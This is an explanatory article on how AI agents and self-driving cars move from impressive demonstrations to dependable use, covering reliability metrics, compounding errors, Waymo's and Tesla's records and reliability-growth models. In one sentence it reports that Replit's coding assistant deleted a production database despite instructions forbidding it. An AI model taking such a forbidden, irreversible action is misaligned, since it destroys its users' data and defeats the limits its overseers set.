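# How autonomous AI agents progress from demonstration to reliable use: plateaus, steps and smooth improvement

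## What does it mean for an agent's progress to be smooth, stepped or stalled?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, choosing each one based on earlier results. For example, an agent can file a travel expense claim instead of just explaining how to do it, as a chatbot would. No definition is generally accepted. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, counts any AI system as an agent if it has tools for taking actions, such as running code or sending messages.

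Agents can often perform a task impressively years before anyone can leave them to do it unattended. Self-driving cars provide the longest record of this gap, and agents that write software or operate office programs are now in it. People disagree about whether these newer agents are improving gradually, in jumps or hardly at all, partly because different people measure different things.

A computer-use agent operates ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, sometimes with code as well. To file an expense claim, for example, it has to find the right receipt in an email, match it to the card charge on the bank's website, fill in the form on the employer's portal, attach evidence of both and submit the claim. A task like this, with many steps that depend on one another, is called a long-horizon task, and researchers usually measure its length by how long a skilled person needs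 to do it.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of 108 computer workflows, includes a harder version of the expense claim. The portal is old and the receipts are messy. Some of the employee's details appear only in an earlier report, a new email changes the task halfway through, and the user has to resolve one inconsistency. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes in the first OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls (single requests to a program) per task, while the older tasks took about 30.

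### Capability, reliability and deployment

Someone who asks whether agents are getting better at expense claims could be asking about any of three curves. Capability is what a system can do at least once. Reliability is how dependably the system repeats that across runs and changed conditions, and how well people can foresee and limit its failures. Deployment is how much real work people give it.

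A common measure of capability is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that the gap between pass@1 and pass@k reveals solutions that an agent can produce, but not consistently. Further training may make those solutions more frequent, but pass@k does not predict or limit what training will achieve.

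An agent's capability can rise while its reliability hardly improves. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general-assistant and customer-service tasks. The researchers ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, injected tool failures and asked each agent how confident it was. Newer models were substantially more accurate, but overall reliability improved only moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on the general-assistant tasks. The reliability score was designed to be independent of accuracy, but the researchers acknowledge that their choice of what to include in it was subjective, so the finding that reliability lags is more trustworthy than the exact size of the lag.

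An agent can also become more reliable without gaining any new ability. Suppose an engineer limits the expense agent to claims with a single receipt, makes it retry when an upload times out, and adds a check of the total before submission. The agent then fails less often. In an interview for *Why AI Agents Fail in Production and How to Build Reliable Ones* (Chaney, 2026), Suman Debnath of the AI-infrastructure company Crusoe attributes many failures in production (routine use for real work) to missing error handling and state management around a model that itself performs well. This is a practitioner's judgement, but it fits a finding by Rabanser and colleagues that smaller models often gave results at least as consistent as those of larger ones.

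Deployment can progress differently from capability because it also depends on people. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the 99.9th percentile of turn length (how long the agent works before it stops) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, whereas capability alone should have produced a jump with each new model. New users let the agent act without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. Anthropic infers a "deployment overhang", meaning that people grant its models less autonomy than the models could handle. Turn length is a rough proxy for autonomy, though, because a faster model shortens it. It also fell after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

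Agents can also go into use before they are reliable enough. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it, one of several incidents that Rabanser and colleagues cite. They add that the reliability an agent needs depends on whether a person oversees it, so one that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works unsupervised.

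### How small errors compound

Long tasks are unforgiving for a simple arithmetical reason. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and nothing repairs an error, the whole task succeeds with probability

p × p × … × p = p^n.

Suppose the expense claim takes 50 steps. At p = 0.99 the agent completes 60.5% of claims, and at p = 0.999 it completes 95.1%. A test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point, but the accounts department would see failures drop from about two claims in five to about one in twenty.

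*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find the length of task an agent can complete with a given probability s. This is ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is the probability of getting each step right. For s = 0.5, that gives about 69 steps at p = 0.99 and about 693 at p = 0.999. Shrinking gains in per-step accuracy can therefore sustain exponential growth in task length, which is why the title calls diminishing returns an illusion.

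*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared how well several curve shapes fit agents' results across 36 pairings of model and task family. The geometric decline that p^n implies fitted best in 28 of them. The other eight showed a cliff, where strong models stayed near perfect up to a critical length and then failed.

Independence is the most doubtful of the assumptions. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and had them keep a running total as new words arrived, a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. Accuracy per turn still fell as the run went on. When the researchers planted wrong totals in earlier turns, later accuracy fell further, so one error made the next more likely. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect. Errors can also share an outside cause. Nikhil Mungel, in a guest post for VentureBeat, warns of correlated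 outages in logins and connectors. These outages concentrate failures in a few runs, so more runs finish without error than p^n predicts for the same average step accuracy.

The same argument can be made with time in place of steps. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of a task, given no failure so far. If it is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, and Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) found that this described the available data on software tasks well. Ord has since concluded that the hazard probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a curve of success against task length cannot establish the decline, because tasks differ in difficulty and a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard can produce the same curve. The formula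 p^n is best treated as a baseline, with departures from it being informative.

Recovery from errors is the departure that matters most in practice. Suppose the expense agent still makes a mistake on one step in a hundred but catches and fixes nine in ten of them. Uncorrected errors then occur on one step in a thousand, and the success rate over 50 steps rises from 60.5% to 95.1%, even though the agent is no more accurate at any step. The remaining errors are those it fails to notice and those it cannot undo, such as a claim already submitted for the wrong amount.

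There is evidence that agents have become better at recovering from mistakes, but they still have much room to improve. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared transcripts of failed runs and found that later models adapted to mistakes much better than GPT-4, which tended to repeat the failed action. Yet the agents in *OSWorld 2.0* used less than 7% of their budget to find and fix their own errors, and they often skipped the final verification.

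### Nines and repeated runs

Engineers count high reliability in nines. Each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate. An agent that mishandles 100 claims in 1,000 has one nine (90% success), one that mishandles 10 has two (99%), and one that mishandles a single claim has three (99.9%). The number of nines is −log₁₀(1 − success rate). Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, used the unit in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy* to play down demonstrations, since a demo that works 90% of the time has reached only the first nine.

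A single success rate doesn't show whether an agent would succeed again on the same task. To measure this, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service test, introduced pass^k, the probability that k separate runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent files a particular claim correctly in 90% of runs, and the runs are independent, its pass^3 on that claim is 0.9³, or 72.9%. Its pass@3, which needs only one success in three, is 99.9%. For a task with c successes in n runs, the estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k of the c successes divided by the number of ways to choose k of the n runs.

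In the original experiment GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed about 61% of retail tasks on a single run, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard and every run independent, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. It was far higher because the agent completed some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) states the general rule that hidden differences between tasks can only raise pass^k above the k-th power of the average success rate. Such differences also appear in the software tasks of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Zhao, 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

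If the agent always fails on claims in foreign currency, the accounts department can give those to a clerk, but if it fails on a random tenth of all claims, somebody has to check every one. Consistency alone does not make an agent useful, however. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero on one group of analytical tasks, and the failures recurred from attempt to attempt.

### Why one record can support three verdicts

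Progress is smooth when each rise in a measure is close to what the trend so far predicts. A step is a rise much larger than that trend predicts over the same interval. A plateau is a period in which a measure barely rises although work on the system continues. These terms describe how a single measure changes over time, and an agent's performance can be measured in many ways.

The following table shows an invented agent that gains exactly one nine per step each year. The last two columns follow from p^n.

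| Year | Success on one step | Nines per step | Success on a 50-step claim | Steps it can complete half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 | 0.5% | about 7 |
| 2 | 99% | 2 | 60.5% | about 69 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 3 | 95.1% | about 693 |
| 4 | 99.99% | 4 | 99.5% | about 6,930 |

The same agent's progress looks different depending on the measure and the scale. On a linear scale, its success rate on single steps plateaus after year 2, rising by less than one percentage point over the next two years. Measured in nines, a logarithmic scale of failure, its reliability improves at a constant rate. On the 50-step claim, the agent goes from useless to usable within a year and then levels off. Task length, in the last column, curves sharply upward on a linear chart but forms a nearly straight line on a logarithmic one.

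Real evaluations show the same spread at a single point in time. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 20.6% when only fully completed tasks count and 54.8% when partial work earns credit. On OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the older and shorter test, the same model scores 83.5%. Someone who saw only the last score would expect little further improvement, because the test has little room left to measure it. The apparent trend also depends on which part of the data is examined. In Anthropic's logs, the longest Claude Code turns nearly doubled in length while the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, which suggests rapid growth if one looks at the most ambitious uses and a plateau if one looks at the typical use.

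Whether progress looks smooth or stepped also depends on how often it is measured. If a developer releases a new model every four months and each adds eight points to a score, a monthly chart shows steps, while a yearly chart shows a steady climb of 24 points a year. Frequent measurement reveals more steps but also picks up more noise, particularly when each point rests on one run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) argues that researchers too often report a success rate from a single run and rarely state how many runs they used. On a test of 108 tasks with a true success rate near 20%, the standard deviation of a single-run score is about four points, enough to create a small apparent step between two equally good models or to hide a real one.

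## How did self-driving cars get from demonstration to daily service?

In 1986 a van at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh steered itself along a road. The public could first hail a car with nobody at the wheel in 2020, and such rides became an everyday service in several American cities from about 2024. Capability, reliability and deployment rose at different times over those forty years, so observers could find reasons to call the technology either nearly finished or hopelessly stuck.

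### The early demonstrations

The Carnegie Mellon van, called Navlab, carried racks of computers and moved slowly. In 1995 a successor steered itself for about 98% of a 2,850-mile trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while the researchers on board worked the accelerator and brake. A person still had to steer for about 50 miles, and nobody could predict which miles those would be.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, then held contests for vehicles with no one on board. In March 2004 it offered a prize for completing a desert course of about 140 miles. No vehicle finished, and the best, from Carnegie Mellon, got a little over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford's was the fastest. In November 2007 the contest moved to a disused air base, where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules among other moving cars. Six finished, and Carnegie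 Mellon won.

The distance covered jumped from seven miles to 132 in nineteen months, but this step required a smaller gain in reliability than it seems to. If the hazard per mile is constant, a vehicle with an even chance of covering seven miles fails about once every 10 miles, and one with an even chance of covering 132 miles fails about once every 190. That gain of 1.3 nines took the contest from no finishers to five.

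Google hired several leading engineers from these contests and started its own project in 2009. One of the team's first goals was to drive ten routes in California, each about 100 miles long, without the person at the wheel taking over. The engineers could keep trying a route until they had one clean run, so the goal measured capability, as pass@k does. The team met the goal in 2010.

In the interview with Patel, Andrej Karpathy recalls riding around Palo Alto in one of these cars in about 2014. The drive was perfect, and he thought the product was very close to ready. But one perfect ride is weak evidence of reliability, because a car that fails on one ride in ten would still give most visitors a perfect ride.

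### The missed forecasts

Many people in the industry made the same inference. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would have self-driving cars within five years. In 2016 Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he predicted that Tesla would have a million robotaxis (driverless taxis) on the road the following year. General Motors planned to launch a large robotaxi service in 2019 through Cruise, its self-driving subsidiary, but postponed it that summer. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel, and Uber sold its self-driving unit two years later.

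Self-driving cars became more reliable between 2014 and 2020, but to a passenger those years looked like a plateau, because a good ride in 2020 felt much like a good ride in 2014. Companies testing in California had to report disengagements, when the software gave up control or the test driver took over for safety. Waymo, the company that Google's project became in 2016, reported one about every 1,200 miles in 2015, 5,100 in 2016, 5,600 in 2017, 11,000 in 2018, 13,000 in 2019 and 30,000 in 2020. These figures are a rough guide, since each company decided which takeovers to report and where to test. They show a 25-fold improvement over five years, most of it in 2016, 2018 and 2020.

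Deployment barely grew during this period. Waymo began charging for rides in the suburbs of Phoenix in December 2018, but nearly all of them had an employee behind the wheel. It opened fully driverless rides to the public there in October 2020 and did not reach its first million miles without a driver until early 2023. Waymo (2023) counted two collisions over that distance that were serious enough for a human driver to report to the police.

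### How Cruise lost its service

In August 2023 California allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human-driven car there struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but hit her. The Cruise car's software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

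The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors ended the robotaxi business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on it. Cruise's cars were driving as well as before, but the crash exposed one rare and severe fault. The way Cruise handled the crash also lost it the trust of the regulators whose approval it needed. Deployment can therefore fall in a single step while the average failure rate stays the same.

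### Waymo's growth from 2024

Waymo's service grew quickly after Cruise withdrew. It had been giving about 10,000 rides a week in May 2023, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Most of the later figures in the table come from the company, which tends to announce round numbers as it passes them. The mileage totals include only miles driven with no human driver in the car.

| Date | Paid rides per week | US metropolitan areas | Driverless miles to date |
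|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 | 3 | – |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | 3 | – |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 4 | – |
| September 2025 | – | 5 | 127 million |
| December 2025 | about 450,000 (an investor's estimate) | 5 | – |
| February 2026 | more than 400,000 | 6 | – |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | – | more than 220 million |
| June 2026 | – | – | about 271 million |
| September 2026 | about 357,000 in California alone | 13 | – |
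| October 2026 | – | 15 | – |

The September 2025 total comes from CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). Hong's *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026) gives the February 2026 ride figure and the latest count of cities.

Waymo added about 17,000 weekly rides per month in the summer of 2024, about 19,000 per month from then until April 2025, and about 23,000 per month over the following year. On a linear chart, this is close to a straight line bending slightly upwards. Proportional growth slowed markedly, as the first doubling in the table took three months and the last took eleven. In March 2026 Waymo had reached 500,000 rides a week, half the number eWeek had suggested it could reach by early 2026 if the 25-fold growth between May 2023 and April 2025 continued at the same rate.

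Waymo's target was a million rides a week by the end of 2026. In December, UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, relaying a TechCrunch report, still gave the figure from earlier in the year, "more than 500,000". Because that figure is an old minimum, we can't tell from it whether the true number had since stayed flat or risen by half.

California's regulator publishes a count of driverless rides. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That was 50% more than a year earlier but only about 8% above the April peak. Rides fell to about 288,000 a week in July and August, which coincided with Waymo's withdrawal from freeways for more than two months. They recovered in September after freeway access returned.

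Mileage allows a rough estimate of Waymo's national ridership from its California ridership. In the second quarter of 2026, Waymo drove about 28 million miles in California and between 41 and 51 million in its five longest-served areas combined. If rides were distributed like miles, the September count for California implies 525,000 to 650,000 rides a week in those five areas, plus additional rides in newer cities. The service had therefore probably grown since March, at about the previous year's pace or somewhat slower.

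*4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's breakdown of Waymo's fleet, gives a much higher estimate of four million trips a month, or about 930,000 a week, nearly the year-end target. To reach that total, the rest of the country would have had to supply 1.6 times as many rides as California. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026) reports a fleet of 4,000 cars in October, so each car would also have had to average about 33 trips a day. Both seem unlikely for a company that had only just opened several of its cities, so the estimate is probably too high.

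### What happened to safety as Waymo grew

Waymo compares its crash record with an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash, whoever was at fault. The first row below comes from a peer-reviewed study that eWeek describes, and the others come from Waymo's own updates, the latest of which covers driving through June 2026.

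| Driverless miles analysed | Fewer serious-injury crashes | Fewer airbag crashes | Fewer crashes with any injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 million | 85% | – | – |
| 170 million | 92% | 83% | 82% |
| 220 million | 94% | 82% | 82% |
| 271 million | 95% | 82% | 82% |

Some of the percentages in these columns are based on few crashes. Waymo's latest estimate is that it had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. This implies that it had about 185, or 0.7 per million miles compared with 3.8 for human drivers. For serious-injury crashes, the difference is 55 out of the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had, so Waymo had about three. The same calculation also gives about three at 170 million miles, which suggests that the next 100 million miles added hardly any. That is encouraging, but two more serious-injury crashes would lower the reduction to about 91%.

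The column for any injury did not change while mileage grew by 60%, so this part of Waymo's reliability, measured against human drivers, stayed flat during its fastest growth in miles. The cars were entering new cities and more varied traffic, so a constant rate may hide some improvement on any given road. There may also be a limit to how far this measure can improve, because better driving by Waymo cannot prevent every crash that someone else causes.

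Minor collisions did become rarer. The Californian regulator's data include any contact, however slight. There were 201 collisions in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, down from about 10.3 in the previous quarter. Hubbard points out that collisions per ride also fell, by about 29%, so the improvement did not come only from extra miles driven without passengers.

Crash rates leave out some of the failures that have most affected the service. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) lists several. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left Waymo's cars blocking streets. In May 2026 one of its cars drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, and the company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles and issued a software update. Another later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, and in November flooding stranded cars in San Francisco.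 A power cut or flood can stop much of a fleet at once, which a per-mile average barely reflects.

Something similar happened on freeways. On 5 November 2026 three driverless Waymos entered a construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Neither the construction-zone encounters, which Waymo says caused no collisions or injuries, nor an earlier set in May makes much difference to crash statistics. The DMV nevertheless found an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned the cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five markets that had them (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

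The comparison with human drivers also has limits. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so the record supports a claim about those roads but few conclusions about others. Deaths are also too rare for even 271 million miles of driving to settle how the cars compare with human drivers on fatal crashes.

### Tesla's robotaxis

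Tesla began public robotaxi rides in Austin on 22 June 2025. The service had 10 to 12 cars, covered about 20 square miles and had an employee in each front passenger seat. Musk had told investors that it would reach half the US population by the end of that year, but TechSpot notes that the deadline passed quietly. Tesla first offered rides without an employee on board on 22 January 2026, in only a few of the cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026).

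Tesla's early robotaxi record was poor. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin, or one every 57,000 miles. That was about four times the rate of minor collisions that Tesla gives for human drivers. The comparison is probably too harsh, because robotaxi operators have to report contacts that most people would never mention. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* describes 43 Tesla robotaxi crash reports, in which the median speed was about one mile an hour.

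Driverless use has since grown quickly from a small base. Tesla reported 380,000 miles without a monitor by late July 2026, over a million by 3 September and about 3.1 million by 18 October. More than two-thirds of the October total came from Austin, and most of the rest from Dallas and Houston. The law still requires a safety driver in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*, the source of the October figures, Tesla counted no injuries over the roughly 3.1 million miles and estimated that human drivers would have had about nine injury crashes. At Waymo's rate there would have been about two, so zero is a good result but does not yet show that Tesla has matched Waymo's safety. Tesla's total also includes no freeway driving.

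In December Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether the total included supervised driving. If it did, it does not measure the same thing as the October figure. In November, Texas had 1,507 Teslas and 1,321 Waymos registered for driverless operation, but Teslarati cautions in *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) that a registered car may not be carrying passengers. Tesla's mileage with no one at the wheel in October was at the level of Waymo's in 2023.

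### The march of nines

Karpathy's name for the long stretch between a good demonstration and a dependable product is the "march of nines". He argues that "every single nine is the same amount of work". As a formula, the failure rate after an amount of work W is

f₀ × 10^(−W/c),

where f₀ is the failure rate at the start and c is the work that one nine costs. Going from one failure in 10 to one in 100 costs as much as going from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, although a casual passenger would notice only the first improvement.

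He estimates that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there, but is unsure of the number. Waymo gained about 1.4 nines between 2015 and 2020, judging by its disengagement figures. Neither estimate can confirm that each nine takes the same amount of work, because team sizes and tools changed over the same years. The idea is better treated as an experienced engineer's rule of thumb that most of the work still lies ahead after an impressive demonstration.

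Karpathy also considers self-driving unfinished, and would call it finished when people no longer need a driving licence. In an October 2025 interview, he said he thought Waymo had very few cars, ran them at a loss and relied on remote staff more than passengers realised. He said he did not know the specifics of Waymo's system, but later figures partly support his view. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several smaller businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and in California 47.9% of Waymo's miles carried no passenger. Its remote team helped cars in the state 161,824 times that quarter, about four times per 100 rides or once every 200 miles, the same rate per mile as in the previous quarter. Waymo says the team advises the software, which keeps control of the car, so this help is less than remote driving, but the cars still depend on it.

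Patel doubts that software agents will have to improve as slowly as self-driving cars did. People often say self-driving was slow because a mistake on the road can kill someone. He puts the human standard at one mistake every 400,000 miles or seven years, and notes that a coding agent would also take much longer to release if it had to go seven years without an error. Karpathy replies that how much mistakes matter depends on the code. They hardly matter in vibe coding, where someone lets a model write a casual program without much checking. But a security flaw in production software could expose the personal data of millions of people, and he considers the possible damage almost unbounded. He adds that software is in some ways harder than driving, because driving is only one of the thousands of tasks people do.

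Speed raises the required reliability further. Patel grants that an agent writing code all day would produce seven years' worth of human output in far less than seven years. Waymo has reported driving 4 million miles a week. At that rate its fleet covers 400,000 miles in less than a day, so an error that an individual driver makes once in many years happens daily. Patel's objection still holds for work in which mistakes do little harm or a person checks the result. One nine (90% reliability) can be enough for that work, but not for a car carrying passengers on a public road. Agents can therefore enter use much earlier than cars did, though they still have most of the nines to gain for anything they do unsupervised.

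Patel's second doubt is about perception. He suggests that much of the time spent on self-driving went into getting cars to recognise their surroundings and use common sense in unfamiliar situations, such as a person waving traffic down the road, and that language models already have much of this ability. Introducing an agent to a new line of work might then be like taking an existing self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but does not take ten years. Karpathy agrees that the models are more general, but he doubts how much of this ability they already have, since they are still fallible and have many gaps.

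Waymo's recent history partly supports both of them. The company expanded from six metropolitan areas to 15 between February and October 2026, so moving a mature system to a new place takes far less than a decade. But its cars continued to have trouble with floods after the software update, although any adult would recognise the danger. Rabanser and colleagues similarly found that reliability lags behind accuracy in language-model agents, so agents seem to gain mostly capability from a better model.

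Karpathy largely concedes that the economics favour agents over cars. A car needs a small, fast model because it has to react at once, while an office agent can usually respond more slowly. Another copy of an agent also costs far less than another car. Karpathy agrees that "bits are a million times easier" than physical things and expects software to spread faster, though he thinks agents working at scale will have to respond quickly too. He still has reservations about law, insurance and public acceptance. Protesters in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, and he expects agents to face something similar.

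Software is easy to copy, which speeds up deployment but doesn't lower the failure rate on any task. Copying also reproduces faults, as Waymo's flood recall showed. Waymo needs factories to expand its fleet from 4,000 cars to a planned 20,000 by the end of 2027. The developer of an office agent could add that many copies in a day, but they would all have the same undiscovered weaknesses.

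## Why does each further gain in reliability take so long?

Most weaknesses stay undiscovered because they are rare. When an agent enters use, a few kinds of failure cause most of the trouble, and engineers soon notice and fix them. The many other kinds are each so rare that one may not appear for thousands of runs. An expense agent might confuse the day and the month on a receipt every week, but process a receipt in two currencies only once a year. In the interview with Patel, Karpathy similarly describes "pockets of behavior that need patching", which show up only when a product is used in the real world.

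### How the long tail slows progress

Number the kinds of failure from the commonest to the rarest, and suppose that the i-th kind occurs at a rate per run of

c × i^(−s),

where c is the rate of the commonest kind and s sets how steeply the rates fall. If s is 2, the second kind is a quarter as common as the first and the tenth is a hundredth as common. The value of s must be above 1, because otherwise the rates of an endless list of kinds would add up to infinity. Suppose also that engineers fix each kind permanently after its first appearance.

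After T runs, a kind has probably appeared if its expected number of appearances is at least one. This is true of the first k kinds, where c × k^(−s) × T = 1, which gives k = (cT)^(1/s). The failures that remain come from the kinds beyond k. Their rates add up to about c × k^(1−s)/(s−1), and substituting for k shows that

the remaining failure rate is proportional to T^(−(1−1/s)).

The sharp cutoff at k is a simplification, since some rare kinds appear early by chance, but averaging over this randomness changes only the constant factor.

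Cutting the failure rate tenfold therefore takes 10^(s/(s−1)) times as much exposure (the amount of real use a system has had). That factor is 1,000 for s = 1.5, 100 for s = 2 and about 32 for s = 3. The table applies the formula, with s = 2, to an expense agent that starts with a 90% success rate.

| Success rate | Claims handled so far | Kinds of failure fixed so far |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0 |
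| 99% | about 480 | about 9 |
| 99.9% | about 48,000 | about 95 |
| 99.99% | about 4.8 million | about 950 |

A large accounts department could supply 480 claims within weeks, but it might never supply 4.8 million.

Each further nine of reliability takes 100 times as much use and about ten times as many fixes as the one before, so the time it takes depends on how fast use grows. If total use doubles every six months, it grows 100-fold in 6.6 doublings, or about 3.3 years, and the nines arrive at even intervals, as in Karpathy's march of nines. If the agent instead handles the same number of claims every month, it reaches the next nine only when it has been in use 100 times as long as it had been at the previous one.

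Waymo's driverless mileage doubled about every eight months between September 2025 and June 2026. At that pace, s = 2 would mean one more nine of reliability every four and a half years. Nobody has established the value of s for driving, so this is only an illustration.

The same exponent appears in the theory of machine learning. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) derives it for the error of a system learning from examples that follow a Zipf distribution, in which frequency falls as a power of rank. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) finds that the number of grammar-like rules a system can learn grows with the number of examples to the power 1/s, just as the number of fixed failures does here. In the 2021 paper, the error falls exponentially when there are only finitely many things to learn, so nines would eventually come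 faster if the list of failures were finite.

### The growth curves of Duane and Crow

Engineers observed this pattern in machinery long before anyone built AI agents. In 1964 J. T. Duane published an analysis of failure records for five types of system. These included hydro-mechanical devices, aircraft generators and a jet engine, according to Britain's Safety and Reliability Society. He plotted the cumulative failure rate against cumulative operating time on two logarithmic axes, and the points fell roughly on straight lines, which means that the failure rate roughly followed a power law.

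*Power law (Duane) model*, from the handbook of the US standards institute NIST, gives the failure rate after t hours of testing as αt^(−β), with β between 0.3 and 0.6 for typical industrial improvement programmes. The long-tail formula gives β = 1 − 1/s, so s = 2 corresponds to β = 0.5, which is within that range. This agreement does not prove that long tails caused Duane's lines, since other processes can also produce power laws. Each further nine multiplies the required exposure by about 46 when β is 0.6, and by about 2,150 when it is 0.3.

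Duane's line describes a trend but gives no margin of error. Larry Crow, of the US Army's Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), produced a statistical version in the early 1970s. In the Crow-AMSAA model, as defined in JMP's *Crow AMSAA* (2026), failures are random events whose expected rate changes over time. The expected number of failures by time t is at^b, and the expected failure rate at that moment is abt^(b−1), where b equals 1 − β.

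In NIST's worked example, a system fails ten times in a 1,500-hour test, with five of the failures in the first 389 hours. The estimate of β is 0.52, and by the end of the test the system should fail about once every 310 hours. But the 80% confidence interval for that figure runs from 158 to 549 hours, because the estimate is based on only ten failures. Measurement also gets harder as a system improves, since there are fewer failures to count.

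Use alone does not make a product more reliable. NIST's *NHPP power law* assumes that once engineers stop making fixes, the failure rate stays at the last level it reached. A product with millions of users can therefore plateau if nobody fixes the causes of its failures.

### Fitting growth curves to self-driving records

Statisticians have used California's disengagement reports to test such models on an AI system. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that nobody can choose the right model in advance from the many available, because outsiders know too little about how the cars learn. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) fitted several models to 51 months of Waymo's reports. Correcting each model for the errors in its earlier predictions improved the forecasts.

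In *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, Hong, Min and colleagues (2021) studied 479 disengagements of four companies' self-driving cars over about 4.3 million miles, from December 2017 to November 2019. After adjusting for how far each car drove, they concluded that three of the companies had improved and that Zoox had not.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, reanalyzed the same records using a simpler model of monthly totals. They allowed for disengagements bunching together more than independent random events would, which widens the margin of error.

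| Company | Disengagements | Rate per 1,000 miles, start to end (Hong and colleagues) | Average change per month (Pan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | about 0.1 to 0.05 | −2.1%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Cruise | 154 | about 0.2 to 0.05 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | about 10 to 0.1 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | about 0.6 throughout | +0.8%, not distinguishable from zero |

The two analyses differ on Waymo, the company with the most data. Waymo's annual figures rose only slightly between 2018 and 2019, and someone with only those two years of data could reasonably have called them a plateau. Pony AI's gain of two nines is less impressive than it looks, because all of its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very few miles.

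Two years of Waymo data could not show whether failures would eventually run out. A Gompertz curve, in which they do, fitted almost exactly as well as a Musa-Okumoto curve, in which they keep appearing ever more slowly. Neither study tested the long-tail exponent directly, because both tracked the failure rate by calendar date rather than by total miles driven.

Disengagements are also a weak measure of reliability growth because they depend on the safety driver's judgment. As the 2020 assessment points out, drivers sometimes take over when they don't need to and sometimes fail to when they should. Their skill as supervisors also changes as the software changes. If drivers come to trust a car more, the disengagement rate can fall without any change in how the car drives.

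### The cost of proof

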